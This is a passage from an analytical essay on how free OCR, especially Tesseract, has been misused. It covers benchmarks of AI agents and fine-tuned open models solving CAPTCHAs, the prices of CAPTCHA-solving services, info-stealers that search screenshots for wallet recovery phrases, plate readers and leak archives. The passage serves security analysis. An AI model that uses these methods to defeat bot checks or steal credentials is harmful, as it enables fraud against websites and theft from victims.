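The two large models beat people on words but failed badly on random characters, possibly because a few clear letters are enough to guess a word but not a random string. Those figures are from mid-2025 and are probably out of date. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had little apparent difficulty with text or image CAPTCHAs. Recent models still fail on some unusual text. On *captcha-llm*, a demonstration site that draws letters as patterns of keyboard characters, Gemini 3 Flash got one image in 628 exactly right and GPT-5.2 got none.

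Newer CAPTCHAs require the visitor to do something, such as slide a puzzle piece into place or click on objects in order. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 such types in May 2025, and the best AI agent solved 40%, compared with 93.3% for people. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 new puzzles of the same 20 types in September 2026. GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 solved between 49% and 69%, and people solved 94%. The two studies used different puzzles and different ways of controlling the browser, so the rise in the AI solve rate is only approximate. Developers have released stronger models than these three, so the current rate is probably higher.

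Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reports success rates on Google's reCAPTCHA v2 of 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 did much worse, mainly because it reasoned for so long that the tests timed out. All three rates are far above the 1% at which the Stanford team called a scheme broken, although a site can also block visitors for other reasons, such as too many attempts from one address.

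Cost matters to an attacker as much as accuracy. In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 18 types of real CAPTCHA and found that they could reliably solve simple recognition tests at about the cost and speed of a person. Tests that required exact positioning or several steps of spatial reasoning remained much harder. Defenders are trying to make tests harder for models while keeping them passable for people. *DualMirage* uses visual illusions that 95.8% of people got past and that blocked up to 100% of attempts by the models tested. These results are provisional, as reCAPTCHA's 0% was in 2011, because attackers haven't yet had much time to train against the new tests.

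Training can quickly make a model with public weights much better at solving CAPTCHAs. Zhang and colleagues started with Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single good graphics card. It solved 11% of their puzzles at first and 72% after training on examples and then practising on the puzzles, slightly more than the best of the three closed models they tested. In *MirrorCAPTCHA* (2026), Wu, Hu and colleagues likewise trained an 8-billion-parameter model that beat the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a collection modelled on the CAPTCHAs of 2,095 real websites.

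In Zhang's experiment, the Qwen model's main weakness before training was failing to submit answers, rather than misreading the puzzles. It submitted an answer in only about a fifth of cases. It already solved 57% of puzzles of the four types that submit automatically, but almost none of the other sixteen types, because it didn't finish the task. After the first round of training, it submitted an answer 97% of the time.

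## Market evidence: software against paid human readers

An attacker who could break CAPTCHAs with software had to weigh doing so against paying people to type the answers. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied that choice in *Re: CAPTCHAs*. They became customers of eight solving services, which charged between $1 and $20 per thousand answers, and sent each service a CAPTCHA every five minutes for up to four and a half months. The images came from 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA. The team also signed up as workers at two of the job sites behind these services. To avoid helping spammers, they solved none of the images they received and instead paid the same service to have its own workers solve them.

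Paid readers at seven of the eight services gave correct answers 86–89% of the time, and the median answer took 14 seconds. The largest service had at least 400 to 500 readers available at once.

Paid human readers were also becoming very cheap. Advertised pay per thousand CAPTCHAs fell from as much as $10 in 2007 to about $1.50 by mid-2008 and $0.75 in 2010, and some workers earned only $0.50. Recruitment had moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. By 2010, customers commonly paid $2 per thousand, and the cheapest services charged $1.

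The earliest evidence of the trade that Motoyama's team found is a blog post from September 2006, within weeks of Google's announcement of Tesseract. It described an advertisement for a full-time CAPTCHA solver, which drew bids of roughly $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs solved. So the market for human readers grew while anyone could download a fairly accurate OCR engine for free. If free OCR had met spammers' needs, they would have had little reason to pay people. Software did solve the easiest CAPTCHAs, however.

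### Two programs that competed with people

Xrumer, a program for posting spam on web forums, had been on sale since 2006, and the team bought a copy for $540. It solved nearly all the CAPTCHAs it supported with 100% accuracy, in a second or less on a cheap laptop, but managed 35% on one harder type. Its author had chosen weak targets, and after version 5.0 came out in October 2008, the makers of major forum software strengthened their CAPTCHAs. By 2010 Xrumer could solve the default test of only one major package. In August 2009 its author added a connection to human solving services, which suggests that his own solvers no longer satisfied his customers.

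The other program, reCaptchaOCR, was a researcher's demonstration that targeted only reCAPTCHA. It correctly solved 30% of images from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009, compared with 75–90% for people. It took 105 seconds per image at its default setting, but a faster setting took 12 seconds and was only one percentage point less accurate. A blog reported on the program on 15 December 2009. By 24 January reCAPTCHA had changed its images again, and nobody updated the solver. Motoyama's team doesn't name the recognition engine inside either program, so neither is direct evidence about Tesseract.

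Their account does show why the Stanford team's 1% standard for a broken CAPTCHA overstates what software can do in practice. Many forums blocked an internet address after five to seven failed attempts. With a limit of five, a solver that is right 1% of the time gets through before the block only about 5% of the time, while one that is right 30% of the time gets through 83% of the time. Widespread failure also makes the solver easier to detect, because a site can see its overall success rate drop and change the test.

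### The break-even calculation

Motoyama and colleagues asked when a solving service should commission software instead of hiring people. If running the software costs almost nothing, the arithmetic is short:

correct answers needed = development cost ÷ price of one human answer

attempts needed = correct answers needed ÷ accuracy

They supposed that a solver costs $10,000 to develop and is right 30% of the time, and that human labour costs $0.50 per thousand correct answers. The software must then produce 20 million correct answers, from about 67 million attempts, before it is cheaper than hiring people. Only the first row of the table is theirs; the others are illustrative.

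| Case | Development cost | Labour per 1,000 | Correct answers needed | Attempts at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $10,000 | $0.50 | 20 million | 67 million |
| Free OCR saves $2,000 | $8,000 | $0.50 | 16 million | 53 million |
| Free OCR saves $9,500 | $500 | $0.50 | 1 million | 3.3 million |
| No free OCR, 2007 wages | $10,000 | $10 | 1 million | 3.3 million |

A saving of $2,000 lowers the threshold by a fifth, about as much as a pay rise from $0.50 to $0.63 per thousand would. The fall in wages since 2007 had raised the threshold twentyfold.

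The $2,000 difference matters even less given how long a developer would need to recover his costs. The team estimated that the whole industry could solve on the order of a million CAPTCHAs a day. A developer who won a tenth of that business would need 200 days to recover $10,000 and 160 days to recover $8,000. He would lose money in both cases, because reCAPTCHA had replaced its images within six weeks.

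For a hard CAPTCHA, the $2,000 guess is probably too high, since the Stanford researchers had found that recognition was the easy part. The $9,500 row is more accurate for a weak test that never changes, where a programmer can clean up the image and then run the OCR engine on it. Free OCR could make a real difference there, although a spammer could also buy Xrumer.

The example suggests that a free component changes misuse only where that component was the expensive or missing input. An attacker who already has a cheap substitute saves at most the price of that substitute. If he spends most of his money on other things, even free reading software hardly changes what he can afford to do.

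Email spammers may have had little to gain from free CAPTCHA-reading software. Using another study's estimate that a spam message advertising drugs earned about $0.00001, Motoyama's team calculated that a new webmail account earned back the price of solving its CAPTCHA, at $1 per thousand, after about 100 messages. They advise taking the figure "with a grain of salt". If it is roughly right, free and perfect software would have saved a spammer the earnings from about 100 messages per account, which matters only if the accounts are shut down almost at once. Phone verification seems to have hindered spammers more. Google had begun to require it from people who opened several accounts, and the team heard that Gmail accounts, which used to sell for $8 per thousand, had become hard to buy at any price.

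### The defender's advantage, and the caveat

In most of computer security, the attacker has the easier job of writing a new virus or spam message, and the defender has to recognise it. Motoyama and colleagues argue that CAPTCHAs reverse these roles, because the website produces new images and the attacker's software must recognise them. A site can switch to a new design in a day if it has one ready, but writing a new solver takes skilled work. One developer wanted $6,500 for a non-exclusive copy of his reCAPTCHA solver. The owner of a human solving service, whom the team calls Mr. E, had tried automated solvers and called them "a big waste of time" because they stopped working too soon.

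That advantage never applied to human solvers, who can learn a new test as quickly as a website's visitors can. When Microsoft introduced a CAPTCHA that asked people to pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs, one solving service supported it within five weeks, at double its usual price.

The team concluded that software had only a niche in the market but added that "a technological breakthrough could reverse this". Later measurements suggest that such a breakthrough did happen, but that it did not come from free OCR.

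*The Matter of Captchas* (Ousat, Schafir and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 open-source solvers for text CAPTCHAs. It lists OCR as a recognition method for only one of them, and most of the rest use neural networks. The existing solvers mostly supported Motoyama's argument, because they worked well on the CAPTCHA design they had trained on but often failed on simple ones they hadn't seen. DeepCAPTCHA, a published model, scored 98% on the design it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on others.

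Object-detection models avoided this problem by finding and naming the letters together, without first cutting the image into separate letters. Ousat's team trained one in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, using 10,000 images they had generated themselves. It could solve CAPTCHAs of 13 other designs, though some took many attempts. It also solved about 20% of CAPTCHAs collected from real websites on the first try. The researchers ran that test on offline copies, so no site could block them. The model still failed on designs with heavy noise or unfamiliar lettering, including Google's and Wikipedia's.

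This weakens the defender's position because a new design no longer always requires a new solver. Suppose, for illustration, that adapting a model to a new design costs $100 rather than $10,000. At $0.50 per thousand correct answers, the adaptation pays for itself after 200,000, which a developer might well reach within six weeks.

### Prices since the breakthrough

Software solvers have also reached the open market. In 2021 *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* compared its own program with five human solving services on reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles. The program was about as accurate as the services and more than 3.5 times as fast as the quickest one. In *How Secure is Your Website?*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that CapSolver, which advertised that it used only AI, sold answers to text CAPTCHAs for $0.40 per thousand. Four services that advertised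 human work charged between $0.60 and $1.39. CapSolver solved over 90% of the text CAPTCHAs in the test, and the researchers concluded from its speed and consistency that no people were involved.

Human labour is still used, partly because it became cheaper too. Dan Woods of the security company F5 took a job at the solving service 2Captcha in 2021 and found that it paid workers $0.30 per thousand text CAPTCHAs and charged customers $0.75. By the time of Jin's study, the pay had fallen to $0.26. At that wage, Motoyama's $10,000 solver would have to produce 38 million correct answers to recover its cost.

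*C-FRAME*, by Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues, measured the CAPTCHA solving that people still did. The team ran automated worker accounts at two human solving services for 92 days in 2023, altering each job to produce an error so that their system never solved a CAPTCHA. They recorded 425,257 requests aimed at 1,417 websites. About 60% were for Twitter, mostly to create accounts in bulk, and others were for concert tickets, visa appointments and government records. The services the team looked at charged about $1 to $4 per thousand CAPTCHAs, and the researchers judged the economics largely unchanged since 2010.

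The study shows steady demand for human solvers, but it can't measure their share of the market, because the accounts received only jobs that the services had sent to workers. It also covered only newer CAPTCHAs, which track a visitor's behaviour and may show a picture puzzle or no puzzle at all. The team cites a 2023 survey in which fewer than 12% of the top websites with CAPTCHAs still used text, so the market open to an engine like Tesseract had become small.

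By 2026 most of the large services combined software with people. According to Capterra's *2Captcha Software Review 2026*, AI models handle most of 2Captcha's tasks and pass the doubtful ones to workers, although the company once advertised purely human solving. AIMultiple, a consultancy, describes Anti-Captcha and DeathByCaptcha as similar hybrids and CapSolver as mainly AI. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) still puts the price of human services at $1 to $4 per thousand CAPTCHAs.

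For *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) bought CAPTCHA solutions from seven services for $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand. All seven services passed Google's reCAPTCHA v2 in all 100 trials. Some took 4 to 11 seconds, which suggests software, and others took 40 to 90 seconds, which fits either people or a real browser running in the background. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the split between software and human solving, and customers don't need one because they order the same way from both.

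The same services averaged a 23% success rate against reCAPTCHA v3, which scores the visitor's browser and behaviour instead of setting a puzzle. Three of them never passed. Of the 35,786 popular sites where the team detected a major anti-bot service, two thirds used v3. Two AI agents that control a web browser also failed all 20 attempts from a new Google account, but passed at least 18 of 20 from an account with a long history of ordinary use. The hard part had become obtaining a trusted identity, which reading software does not supply.

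Free software now solves the CAPTCHA puzzles that remain. Models running on the attacker's own computer passed 92.6% of live reCAPTCHA sessions in *Robot Visions* (2026), and the solver in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) passed all 100 of its sessions. Paying per call for a general-purpose model may still cost more than paying human solvers. Wang and colleagues put the expected cost per success on the easier tests at less than 10 cents, an upper limit far above the 0.1 to 0.4 cents that a human service charges.

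### What market data miss

Price lists omit solvers that programmers write for their own use. Such a solver may keep working longer than one that is sold, because a site is less likely to notice a few thousand attempts than a few million. Motoyama's argument about short-lived solvers applies mainly to widely used software, so it could understate how useful a free engine was to someone working on a small scale.

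Services that claim to use human readers can also conceal their use of software. In 2010, one such service returned some correct answers within a few seconds, and Motoyama and colleagues could not explain how. It may have used an OCR program, but they had no way to check.

Sales figures also don't record why customers leave. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) reproduces a discussion in which someone asks whether he still needs "human farms", since paying a person still seems the most convenient option. Another user replies that he has been creating GitHub accounts in bulk by giving audio CAPTCHAs to Google's Gemini, without any solving service. This is one user's unverified boast, but if it is true, such misuse would appear in sales figures as a fall in demand for solving services.

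CAPTCHA prices are an even poorer guide to misuse involving private documents. A CAPTCHA contains no secrets, so a spammer loses nothing by showing it to a stranger. Someone with stolen bank statements or photographs of passwords has good reason not to send them to hundreds of low-paid workers, any of whom could keep a copy. These workers are hardly a substitute for software in his case, so he would compare a free OCR engine with commercial software or with reading the images himself.

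## Case reports: malware that reads images

In 2024 the South Korean security company AhnLab found attackers using Tesseract to pick out the few images worth money from the thousands that an infected computer may hold. AhnLab called their malware TesseractStealer, and it is the most direct published case of criminals building Tesseract into their own tools.

### What TesseractStealer did

TesseractStealer is an information stealer, malware that searches an infected device for valuable data and sends it to the attacker. According to AhnLab's *ViperSoftX Uses Deep Learning-based Tesseract to Exfiltrate Information*, attackers installed it on computers they had already infected with ViperSoftX, malware that usually poses as a tool for running paid software without a licence. Security companies had been following ViperSoftX since 2020. It could steal cryptocurrency data and run the attackers'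 commands, and they used it to install TesseractStealer and other malware. AhnLab's antivirus signature for TesseractStealer dates from 29 April 2024.

The malware included a copy of the Tesseract library and a model for reading English. It extracted the text from ordinary image files on the computer and compared it with a list of phrases. When it found a match, it sent the image to the attackers' server. AhnLab published the list, which has 29 entries. Most resemble the instructions a cryptocurrency wallet displays during setup. One entry, "do not create a digital copy such as a screenshot", was there to find screenshots people had taken of that warning.

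Such a screenshot is valuable because it may also contain the wallet's recovery phrase, a string of 12 to 24 ordinary words that restores the wallet on any device. Bonderud explains in *SpyAgent malware targets crypto wallets by stealing screenshots* that people often take screenshots of these phrases because they are too long to remember. Anyone who has the phrase can move the money, and the owner can't reverse the transfer.

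Tesseract did only one of the four steps in this theft, which was to read the text in the images. ViperSoftX gave the attackers access to the computers that held the images, and may also have collected them. A simple list of phrases was enough to interpret the text, because wallets use predictable wording. The attackers still had to restore each wallet and empty it, and AhnLab does not report whether they did.

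Tesseract therefore helped the attackers choose which pictures to steal. It only had to recognise one of the stock phrases on the same screen as the recovery phrase, because the attackers received the picture and could read the recovery phrase themselves. If a program misreads 5% of words, and its errors are independent, it gets a five-word phrase entirely right about 77% of the time. The engine HP released could nearly have matched that accuracy on clean black-and-white text, but the attackers used version 5, which reads with a neural network.

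The same attackers probably gained more from another open-source program, Quasar RAT, than from Tesseract. Quasar RAT lets its operator control a computer remotely, record keystrokes and collect saved passwords, which reduces the need to search a victim's old screenshots. The attackers had been using ViperSoftX to install it since at least July 2023, and AhnLab saw them install it on a large number of systems from March 2024.

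### Where other stealers got their OCR

Malware read pictures before TesseractStealer appeared. In March 2023, the security company ESET (2023) reported the first known Android malware to use OCR. Criminals had added it to fake copies of the messaging app Telegram, promoted to Chinese speakers through Google advertisements and YouTube channels. The fake apps used ML Kit, a Google toolkit that developers use in legitimate apps, to search the phone's pictures for words such as "mnemonic", another name for a recovery phrase.

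SparkCat, which also used ML Kit, reached far more phones. Kaspersky's *Take my money* (2025) reports finding it in Google Play apps with more than 242,000 downloads, and it was the first stealer found in Apple's App Store. In one food-delivery app, it asked for access to the photo gallery when the user opened a customer support chat, where such a request looks normal. Its operators searched for words in nine languages. They could also select pictures by the number and length of the words in them, so they could still get a picture if a keyword was misread. Apple and Google removed the infected apps in February 2025, but Kaspersky (2026) found a new variant in two App Store apps and one Google Play app the following year.

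The developer of Rhadamanthys, a Windows stealer that criminals rent, added its own recognition module. Recorded Future's *Rhadamanthys Stealer Adds Innovative AI Feature in Version 0.7.0* (2024) gives the price as $250 for 30 days or $550 for 90. The new version, released in June 2024, picked out pictures on the victim's computer that were likely to contain a recovery phrase, and extracted the phrase on the attacker's server. The developer advertised this as AI, but Check Point Research's *CopyRh(ight)adamantys Campaign* (2024) found that the module used much older machine learning, typical of OCR software. It could read only common fonts, could not read handwriting, and did badly on text in mixed colours. It was still good enough for screenshots, and customers needed no programming skill to use it. By October 2025, according to hasherezade's *Rhadamanthys 0.9.x* (2025), the stealer had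 become one of the dominant ones, and prices started at $299 a month.

Other attackers stole pictures without first selecting them on the victim's device. Ryu's *New Android SpyAgent Campaign Steals Crypto Credentials via Image Recognition* describes more than 280 fake apps that had targeted Korean phones since January 2024. The apps uploaded every picture, along with contacts and text messages, and the attackers ran OCR on their own server. Kaspersky (2025) found that most versions of SparkKitty, discovered later, also took every picture they could reach. A related group of apps used ML Kit, but only to select pictures that contained a few lines of text.

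The table orders these cases by the earliest activity investigators reported. One of them is CherryBlos, which Trend Micro found in four Android apps (*Related CherryBlos and FakeTrade Android Malware Involved in Scam Campaigns*). CherryBlos used OCR to extract text from images and sent its operators the text instead of the images. It also tricked people into typing their recovery phrases into fake wallet screens.

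| Malware | Earliest reported date | Source of OCR | Where the OCR ran | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Telegram apps | March 2023 | Google ML Kit | Victim's phone | Not reported |
| CherryBlos | April 2023 | Not named | Victim's phone | 4 apps |
| SpyAgent | January 2024 | Not named | Attackers' server | Over 280 apps |
| SparkKitty | February 2024 | None in most versions; ML Kit in related apps | Victim's phone, in the related apps | Over 10,000 installs of one app |
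| SparkCat | March 2024 | Google ML Kit | Victim's phone | Over 242,000 Google Play downloads |
| TesseractStealer | April 2024 | Tesseract 5 | Victim's computer | Not reported |
| Rhadamanthys 0.7 | June 2024 | Its own module | Victim's computer, then attacker's server | Not reported |

The scale figures count apps and downloads, which are poor guides to the number of thefts. Many of the people who made SparkCat's 242,000 downloads may have refused access to their photos or owned no cryptocurrency. Ryu calls SpyAgent "not widely prevalent" despite its 280 apps. None of these reports gives the number of wallets the attackers emptied by reading pictures or the amount they took. Security companies also mostly see attacks on their own customers, as Check Point Research notes about its map of victims.

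Reports like these can show that criminals use OCR on stolen pictures, and often how they do it, but not how common it is or whether Tesseract's release made it more common.

### If Tesseract had never been published

The table allows a rougher comparison. The phone malware known to use ML Kit would have worked the same way without Tesseract, and Rhadamanthys had its own module, which Check Point doesn't trace to any published engine. Ryu doesn't name the engine on SpyAgent's server, so it might have been Tesseract, but a thief can run any OCR software on his own server, including a commercial package.

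The remaining case is TesseractStealer, whose developers were working on Windows and so could not use ML Kit, a toolkit for phone apps. They could have tried an older free engine, such as GOCR or Ocrad. Both were much worse than Tesseract on scanned paper, but they matched it on a screen font in the small 2010 comparison, and screenshots contain that kind of lettering. Writing their own OCR module would have been harder. The Rhadamanthys team did it, but hasherezade thought they had been experienced developers from the start. The TesseractStealer developers could not yet have rented Rhadamanthys for its OCR, because the version with OCR came out two months after AhnLab's signature for TesseractStealer.

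The attackers could also have sent every picture to their own server, as SpyAgent did. Suppose, for illustration, that they have 1,000 victims with 2,000 pictures each, and that a picture takes up 2 megabytes. Each victim's computer must then upload 4 gigabytes, and the server must hold 4 terabytes. That is affordable, though the uploads take time and might attract notice. A person who looks at one picture every second would need about 33 minutes per victim and about 556 hours for all two million pictures, so the attackers would still want OCR, but would run it on their own machines instead of the victims'.

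Reading pictures on the victim's computer mainly saves the attackers traffic and storage, but it also reveals what they are looking for. AhnLab could publish the list of search phrases because the malware had to include it. With SparkKitty, investigators could only infer the purpose from the apps' cryptocurrency themes. Kaspersky malware expert Dmitry Kalinin said only that the attackers "may later try to find" confidential data in the stolen photos.

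Malware that uploads every image can harm victims more than malware that first uses OCR to select images. SpyAgent's operators took private photographs unrelated to money and left them on a badly configured server where strangers could see them. Without a convenient OCR library for Windows, TesseractStealer's developers might have stolen more pictures.

Tesseract therefore probably saved one group of criminals some programming and bandwidth. It did not supply anything that was missing or hard to get, because the hard part was getting malware onto the computers, which ViperSoftX had been doing for years.

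A fair objection to this argument is that the substitutes in the table all date from a time when good OCR had been free for more than 15 years. If HP had kept its engine proprietary and others had followed its example, free OCR might have been scarcer in 2024. The table can show that Tesseract was replaceable by then, but not whether its release helped to make it replaceable. The objection would carry more weight if malware had used Tesseract in the first years after its release, when it had few free rivals of similar quality, but no such case is known.

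### Why it took almost 18 years

The public could download a working copy of Tesseract by mid-2006. TesseractStealer, which seems to be the earliest published case of malware that includes the engine, was documented in April 2024, about 18 years later. That gap applies only to stealing secrets from people's pictures, because criminals had long used image-reading software such as Xrumer for other purposes.

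Schneier (2025), a well-known writer on computer security, wrote in *Screenshot-Reading Malware* that he had not heard of SparkCat's tactic before, although ESET had described it two years earlier. A reader, Clive Robinson, asked why the tactic had taken so long to appear, given that people had been running OCR on home computers for more than thirty years. He answered that few criminals had needed it until cryptocurrency became so valuable, because a passphrase lets a thief take the money anonymously and gives him time to launder it.

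ESET, AhnLab, Kaspersky and Check Point all recovered the search terms the attackers used, and in every case the terms were mainly for finding the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. People also kept pictures of passwords and bank cards, but those usually take more work to turn into money, and a bank can sometimes stop or reverse a payment. A recovery phrase gives immediate control of the wallet, and software can recognise one from a list of standard words. Rhadamanthys contained the official list of 2,048 words from which many wallets draw their phrases.

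Valuable targets can't explain the whole delay, because Bitcoin was already worth thousands of dollars a coin in 2017 and the first report came in 2023. Criminals may have had easier methods. ViperSoftX was stealing wallet data in 2020 without reading images, and other malware swapped the wallet addresses that people copied and pasted. Attackers would have had little reason to add OCR until they had used these simpler methods and wanted more from each infected machine.

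Slow computers are a weak explanation for the lack of reports of image-reading malware on PCs. At the speed Selinger measured in 2007, Tesseract could have searched 2,000 pictures in about 11 hours, and malware can run for much longer than that. Early phones were a more serious obstacle, but only to malware on phones.

The software itself was a bigger problem, because the first public Tesseract could not handle ordinary colour pictures. A criminal would have had to convert and clean them up first. TesseractStealer came with Leptonica, an image-processing library that Tesseract now uses, so the malware's developers benefited from years of maintenance as well as from HP's original release. The delay is about six years if counted from 2018, when the neural-network version came out.

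Earlier cases may also have gone unreported. This is a serious possibility wherever the OCR runs on a server, because an investigator who examines the infected phone sees only pictures being uploaded. According to TechSpot, Ryu discovered SpyAgent after tracing stolen data to the attackers' servers and gaining access to them. If the attackers had secured those servers properly, he would probably have known that they took pictures but not that they ran OCR on them. Any malware that uploaded pictures between 2006 and 2023 could have sent them to a server that ran OCR.

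Analysts are much less likely to miss OCR that runs on the victim's device than OCR that runs on a server, because the malware or the app that carries it must contain the engine. In 2023, ESET called on-device OCR a first for Android malware, and a few months later Dark Reading's *CherryBlos Malware Uses OCR to Pluck Android Users' Cryptocurrency* described it as "somewhat unusual". Malware of this kind was therefore probably rare before then, however common server-side OCR may have been.

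All seven cases in the table fall within 15 months. They aren't fully independent, since Kaspersky believes that SparkKitty and SparkCat are connected, and some of the attackers may have copied ideas from published reports about the others. But phone and PC malware took up OCR at almost the same time, and each used an engine that suited its device. If lack of access to an engine had been holding criminals back, the PC cases should have come years before the phone cases, because Tesseract was available for PCs much earlier. The timing fits better with a change in the pictures' value, or with criminals imitating one another.

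The absence of known misuse in the years after the release was therefore weak evidence of safety. In 2016, as far as anyone knew, Tesseract had been public for ten years without appearing in any information stealer. Its ability to read screenshots became useful to these thieves only when people began using screenshots to store the credentials that gave access to their money, which HP could hardly have foreseen in 2005.

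## Deployed systems: number plates, leaked archives and censorship

Programmers have also built Tesseract into systems for monitoring streets and searching archives. These are easier to examine than malware, because the people who run them often explain how they work. Tesseract's presence in such a system shows that somebody found it useful, but whether the system would have been worse or wouldn't have existed without it depends on what else the builders could have used.

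### A plate reader for anyone with a camera

OpenALPR is a program that reads number plates in photographs or video. Its developers built it largely from two free components, Tesseract and the image-analysis library OpenCV. In 2015, Vice's *License Plate Tracking Has Gone Open-Source* reported that it could monitor a video stream in the background and worked with several popular programming languages. Police forces already had plate readers, but now any programmer could have one free. A paid version, at $50 a month per camera, also kept a full history of the plates it detected. BetaNews' *Run your own license plate recognition system with OpenALPR* suggested a harmless use, having a house recognise the family's cars, and a worrying one, recording who visits a neighbour and when.

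Little in American law prevented the second use. Jennifer Lynch, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, said at the time that a handful of states restricted private plate readers, and that people elsewhere could use them freely unless doing so amounted to stalking or harassment.

But OpenALPR returned only text and could not look up a car's owner. One camera covers one stretch of road, so following a person across a city requires sightings from many places, which plate-reading software does not supply. Vice contrasted OpenALPR with the company Vigilant Solutions, whose database held some 550 million entries, largely from a firm that served the car repossession trade. In 2016 a hobbyist used a telephoto lens and a laptop to read plates on a motorway from an overpass. Hackaday's *Big Brother And Others Are Watching Your Car* (2016) reports that the laptop struggled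 with the load and that a car park would have been more realistic.

Tait Brown, an Australian designer and web developer, wrote a 57-line program that used OpenALPR to read number plates in frames from a dashboard camera, then looked them up on the state of Victoria's public website for checking registrations. He then discovered that the state's police had tried out a similar system, BlueNet, at an estimated cost of $86 million for 220 vehicles, or about $391,000 each.

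Brown admitted that he had "absolutely no clue" what the $86 million covered, and guessed that part of it would pay for replacing old databases. He also could not say how his program's accuracy compared with BlueNet's. In his follow-up, *Remember the $86 million license plate scanner I replicated*, he called his original claim "click-bait" and explained that he had first tested fewer than ten images, chosen because they suited the software. He then filmed traffic through a windscreen with his phone, and the program identified a car with a cancelled registration. But the open version of OpenALPR was out of date and much weaker than the company's paid service, which read plates in frames where Brown could not find one. Choosing the Australian settings halved the number of plates it read.

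Brown spent only about ten hours on the footage and code, which is good evidence that free components make a prototype quick to build. But his experiment is poor evidence about a police system that had to meet a 95% accuracy target and reportedly worked at up to 200 km/h. The registration website mattered as much as the OCR, because it linked the plate number to information about the car. If it had returned the owner's name and address, Brown's program would have been far more dangerous, even if it read plates no better.

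In January 2020 Rekor Systems, which by then sold OpenALPR, offered homeowners a version called Watchman for $5 a month. Businesses and police paid about ten times as much. Rekor's chief executive said the cheap version was just as accurate, according to Engadget's *Anyone with a camera and $5 can now have a license plate* (2020), but buyers could not use it to find a driver's name, address or past locations. OpenALPR's *Choose a Watchman plan and get started with ALPR* lists further limits, including alerts for only five plates and five days of stored data.

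Engadget presented this as the first sale to ordinary people, but it was also a price rise. A company email copied into *OpenALPR*, a thread on a forum for security camera owners, announced that the $5 plan would replace a free one. A forum member pointed out that the open-source code was by then a few years old. Tesseract helped the project get started, but the commercial product had moved so far from the open-source version that it would be an exaggeration to credit Tesseract with it.

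No known case involves a private person using OpenALPR to stalk or harass someone. Most documented abuse comes from police officers with access to large camera networks. The Institute for Justice (2026), a public interest law firm, keeps a database of such incidents, and Jarrett (2026), in *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use*, counted 170 of them in late August 2026. Some are accidents, such as police holding innocent people at gunpoint after a camera misread a plate. Others are clearly misuse, and the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* puts cases of that kind in the dozens. In September 2026, Florida police arrested a sheriff's deputy who had allegedly searched the network of Flock, a plate-reader company, 300 times for a woman he wanted to date.

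These officers did not need OpenALPR, and it would not have given them what they were looking for. But misuse by private individuals could easily go unnoticed. Reporters discovered the Florida case after noticing odd patterns in the department's audit data, and internal audits revealed several others, but nobody audits a neighbour who runs the software on a laptop at his window. A stalker with one camera could also watch the recording himself, so OCR might have made little difference even in a proven case.

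Private individuals can now build plate-reading networks too. *Cops Not Happy When Man Creates Flock-Style Camera* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Canadian software engineer who collects only the plates of police cars. TechSpot's *An engineer built a Flock-like camera to detect police cars* (2026) reports that officers visited him afterwards. SparrowMap invites volunteers to point old phones at the street and puts the government vehicles they record on a public map. Its operators promise that the phone will destroy everyone else's plates before sending anything. Neither project is known to use Tesseract. SparrowMap's protection for ordinary drivers depends on its operators' choice, and someone else could build a similar network that keeps every plate.

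### Three million files in eleven days

Journalists made the clearest large-scale use of Tesseract on other people's private documents. In 2015 the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung shared 11.5 million leaked files with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). The files came from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies, and the resulting stories became known as the Panama Papers. Many of the files were unsearchable scans. Mar Cabra, who led ICIJ's data team, explained in *Wrangling 2.6TB of data* that the team extracted their text with Tesseract on 30 to 40 rented Amazon servers.

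Searching was essential at this scale. For a later leak of 13.6 million documents, the Paradise Papers, ICIJ (2018) calculated that one journalist working around the clock and spending a minute on each file would need 26 years.

The arithmetic for the OCR comes from a set of slides by Cabra, *ICIJ’s leak refinery*. The slides don't name the leak, but their 35 machines match her account of the Panama Papers. They give 3 million files at 10 seconds each:

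3,000,000 × 10 seconds = 30,000,000 seconds, or about 347 days

347 days ÷ 35 machines = 9.9 days

Cabra rounded the first result up to a year and so arrived at 11 days.

The slides don't give a cost, but the rent can be estimated. They list the machines as "g2.xlarge", which is not among Amazon's sizes for that family. Vantage's *g2.2xlarge* lists the nearest match at $0.65 an hour. At that rate, 347 days of machine time costs about $5,400, or less than a fifth of a cent per file. The 2015 price may have differed, and storage and staff would cost extra, but typists would still have cost far more. At the 38 cents a page that typing cost in developing countries in 2001, 3 million single pages would come to $1.1 million, and one typist would need 7,500 months.

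Cabra nevertheless told Datanami (*Inside the Panama Papers*, 2016) that OCR was "a real nightmare" and the part that really took time. The eleven-day computing estimate leaves out the work of building the system. The files also arrived in instalments, in formats her team had sometimes never heard of. More than 370 reporters then spent much of a year working out what the documents meant. Tesseract made the archive searchable, but people still had to recognise a politician's relative or a suspicious loan.

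ICIJ could have used a commercial program, and apparently did. For its first big offshore leak, published in 2013, it relied on Nuix, software that law firms and investigators use to search large document collections. The vendor donated a limited number of licences, and ICIJ wrote that it could not have afforded the list price. Nuix (2016) announced that its OCR had also made millions of the Panama Papers' scans searchable, and quoted ICIJ's director, Gerard Ryle, calling the software "an indispensable part" of the work. A Nuix vice-president told Reuters (Kaye, 2016) that the job might have taken months or years without it.

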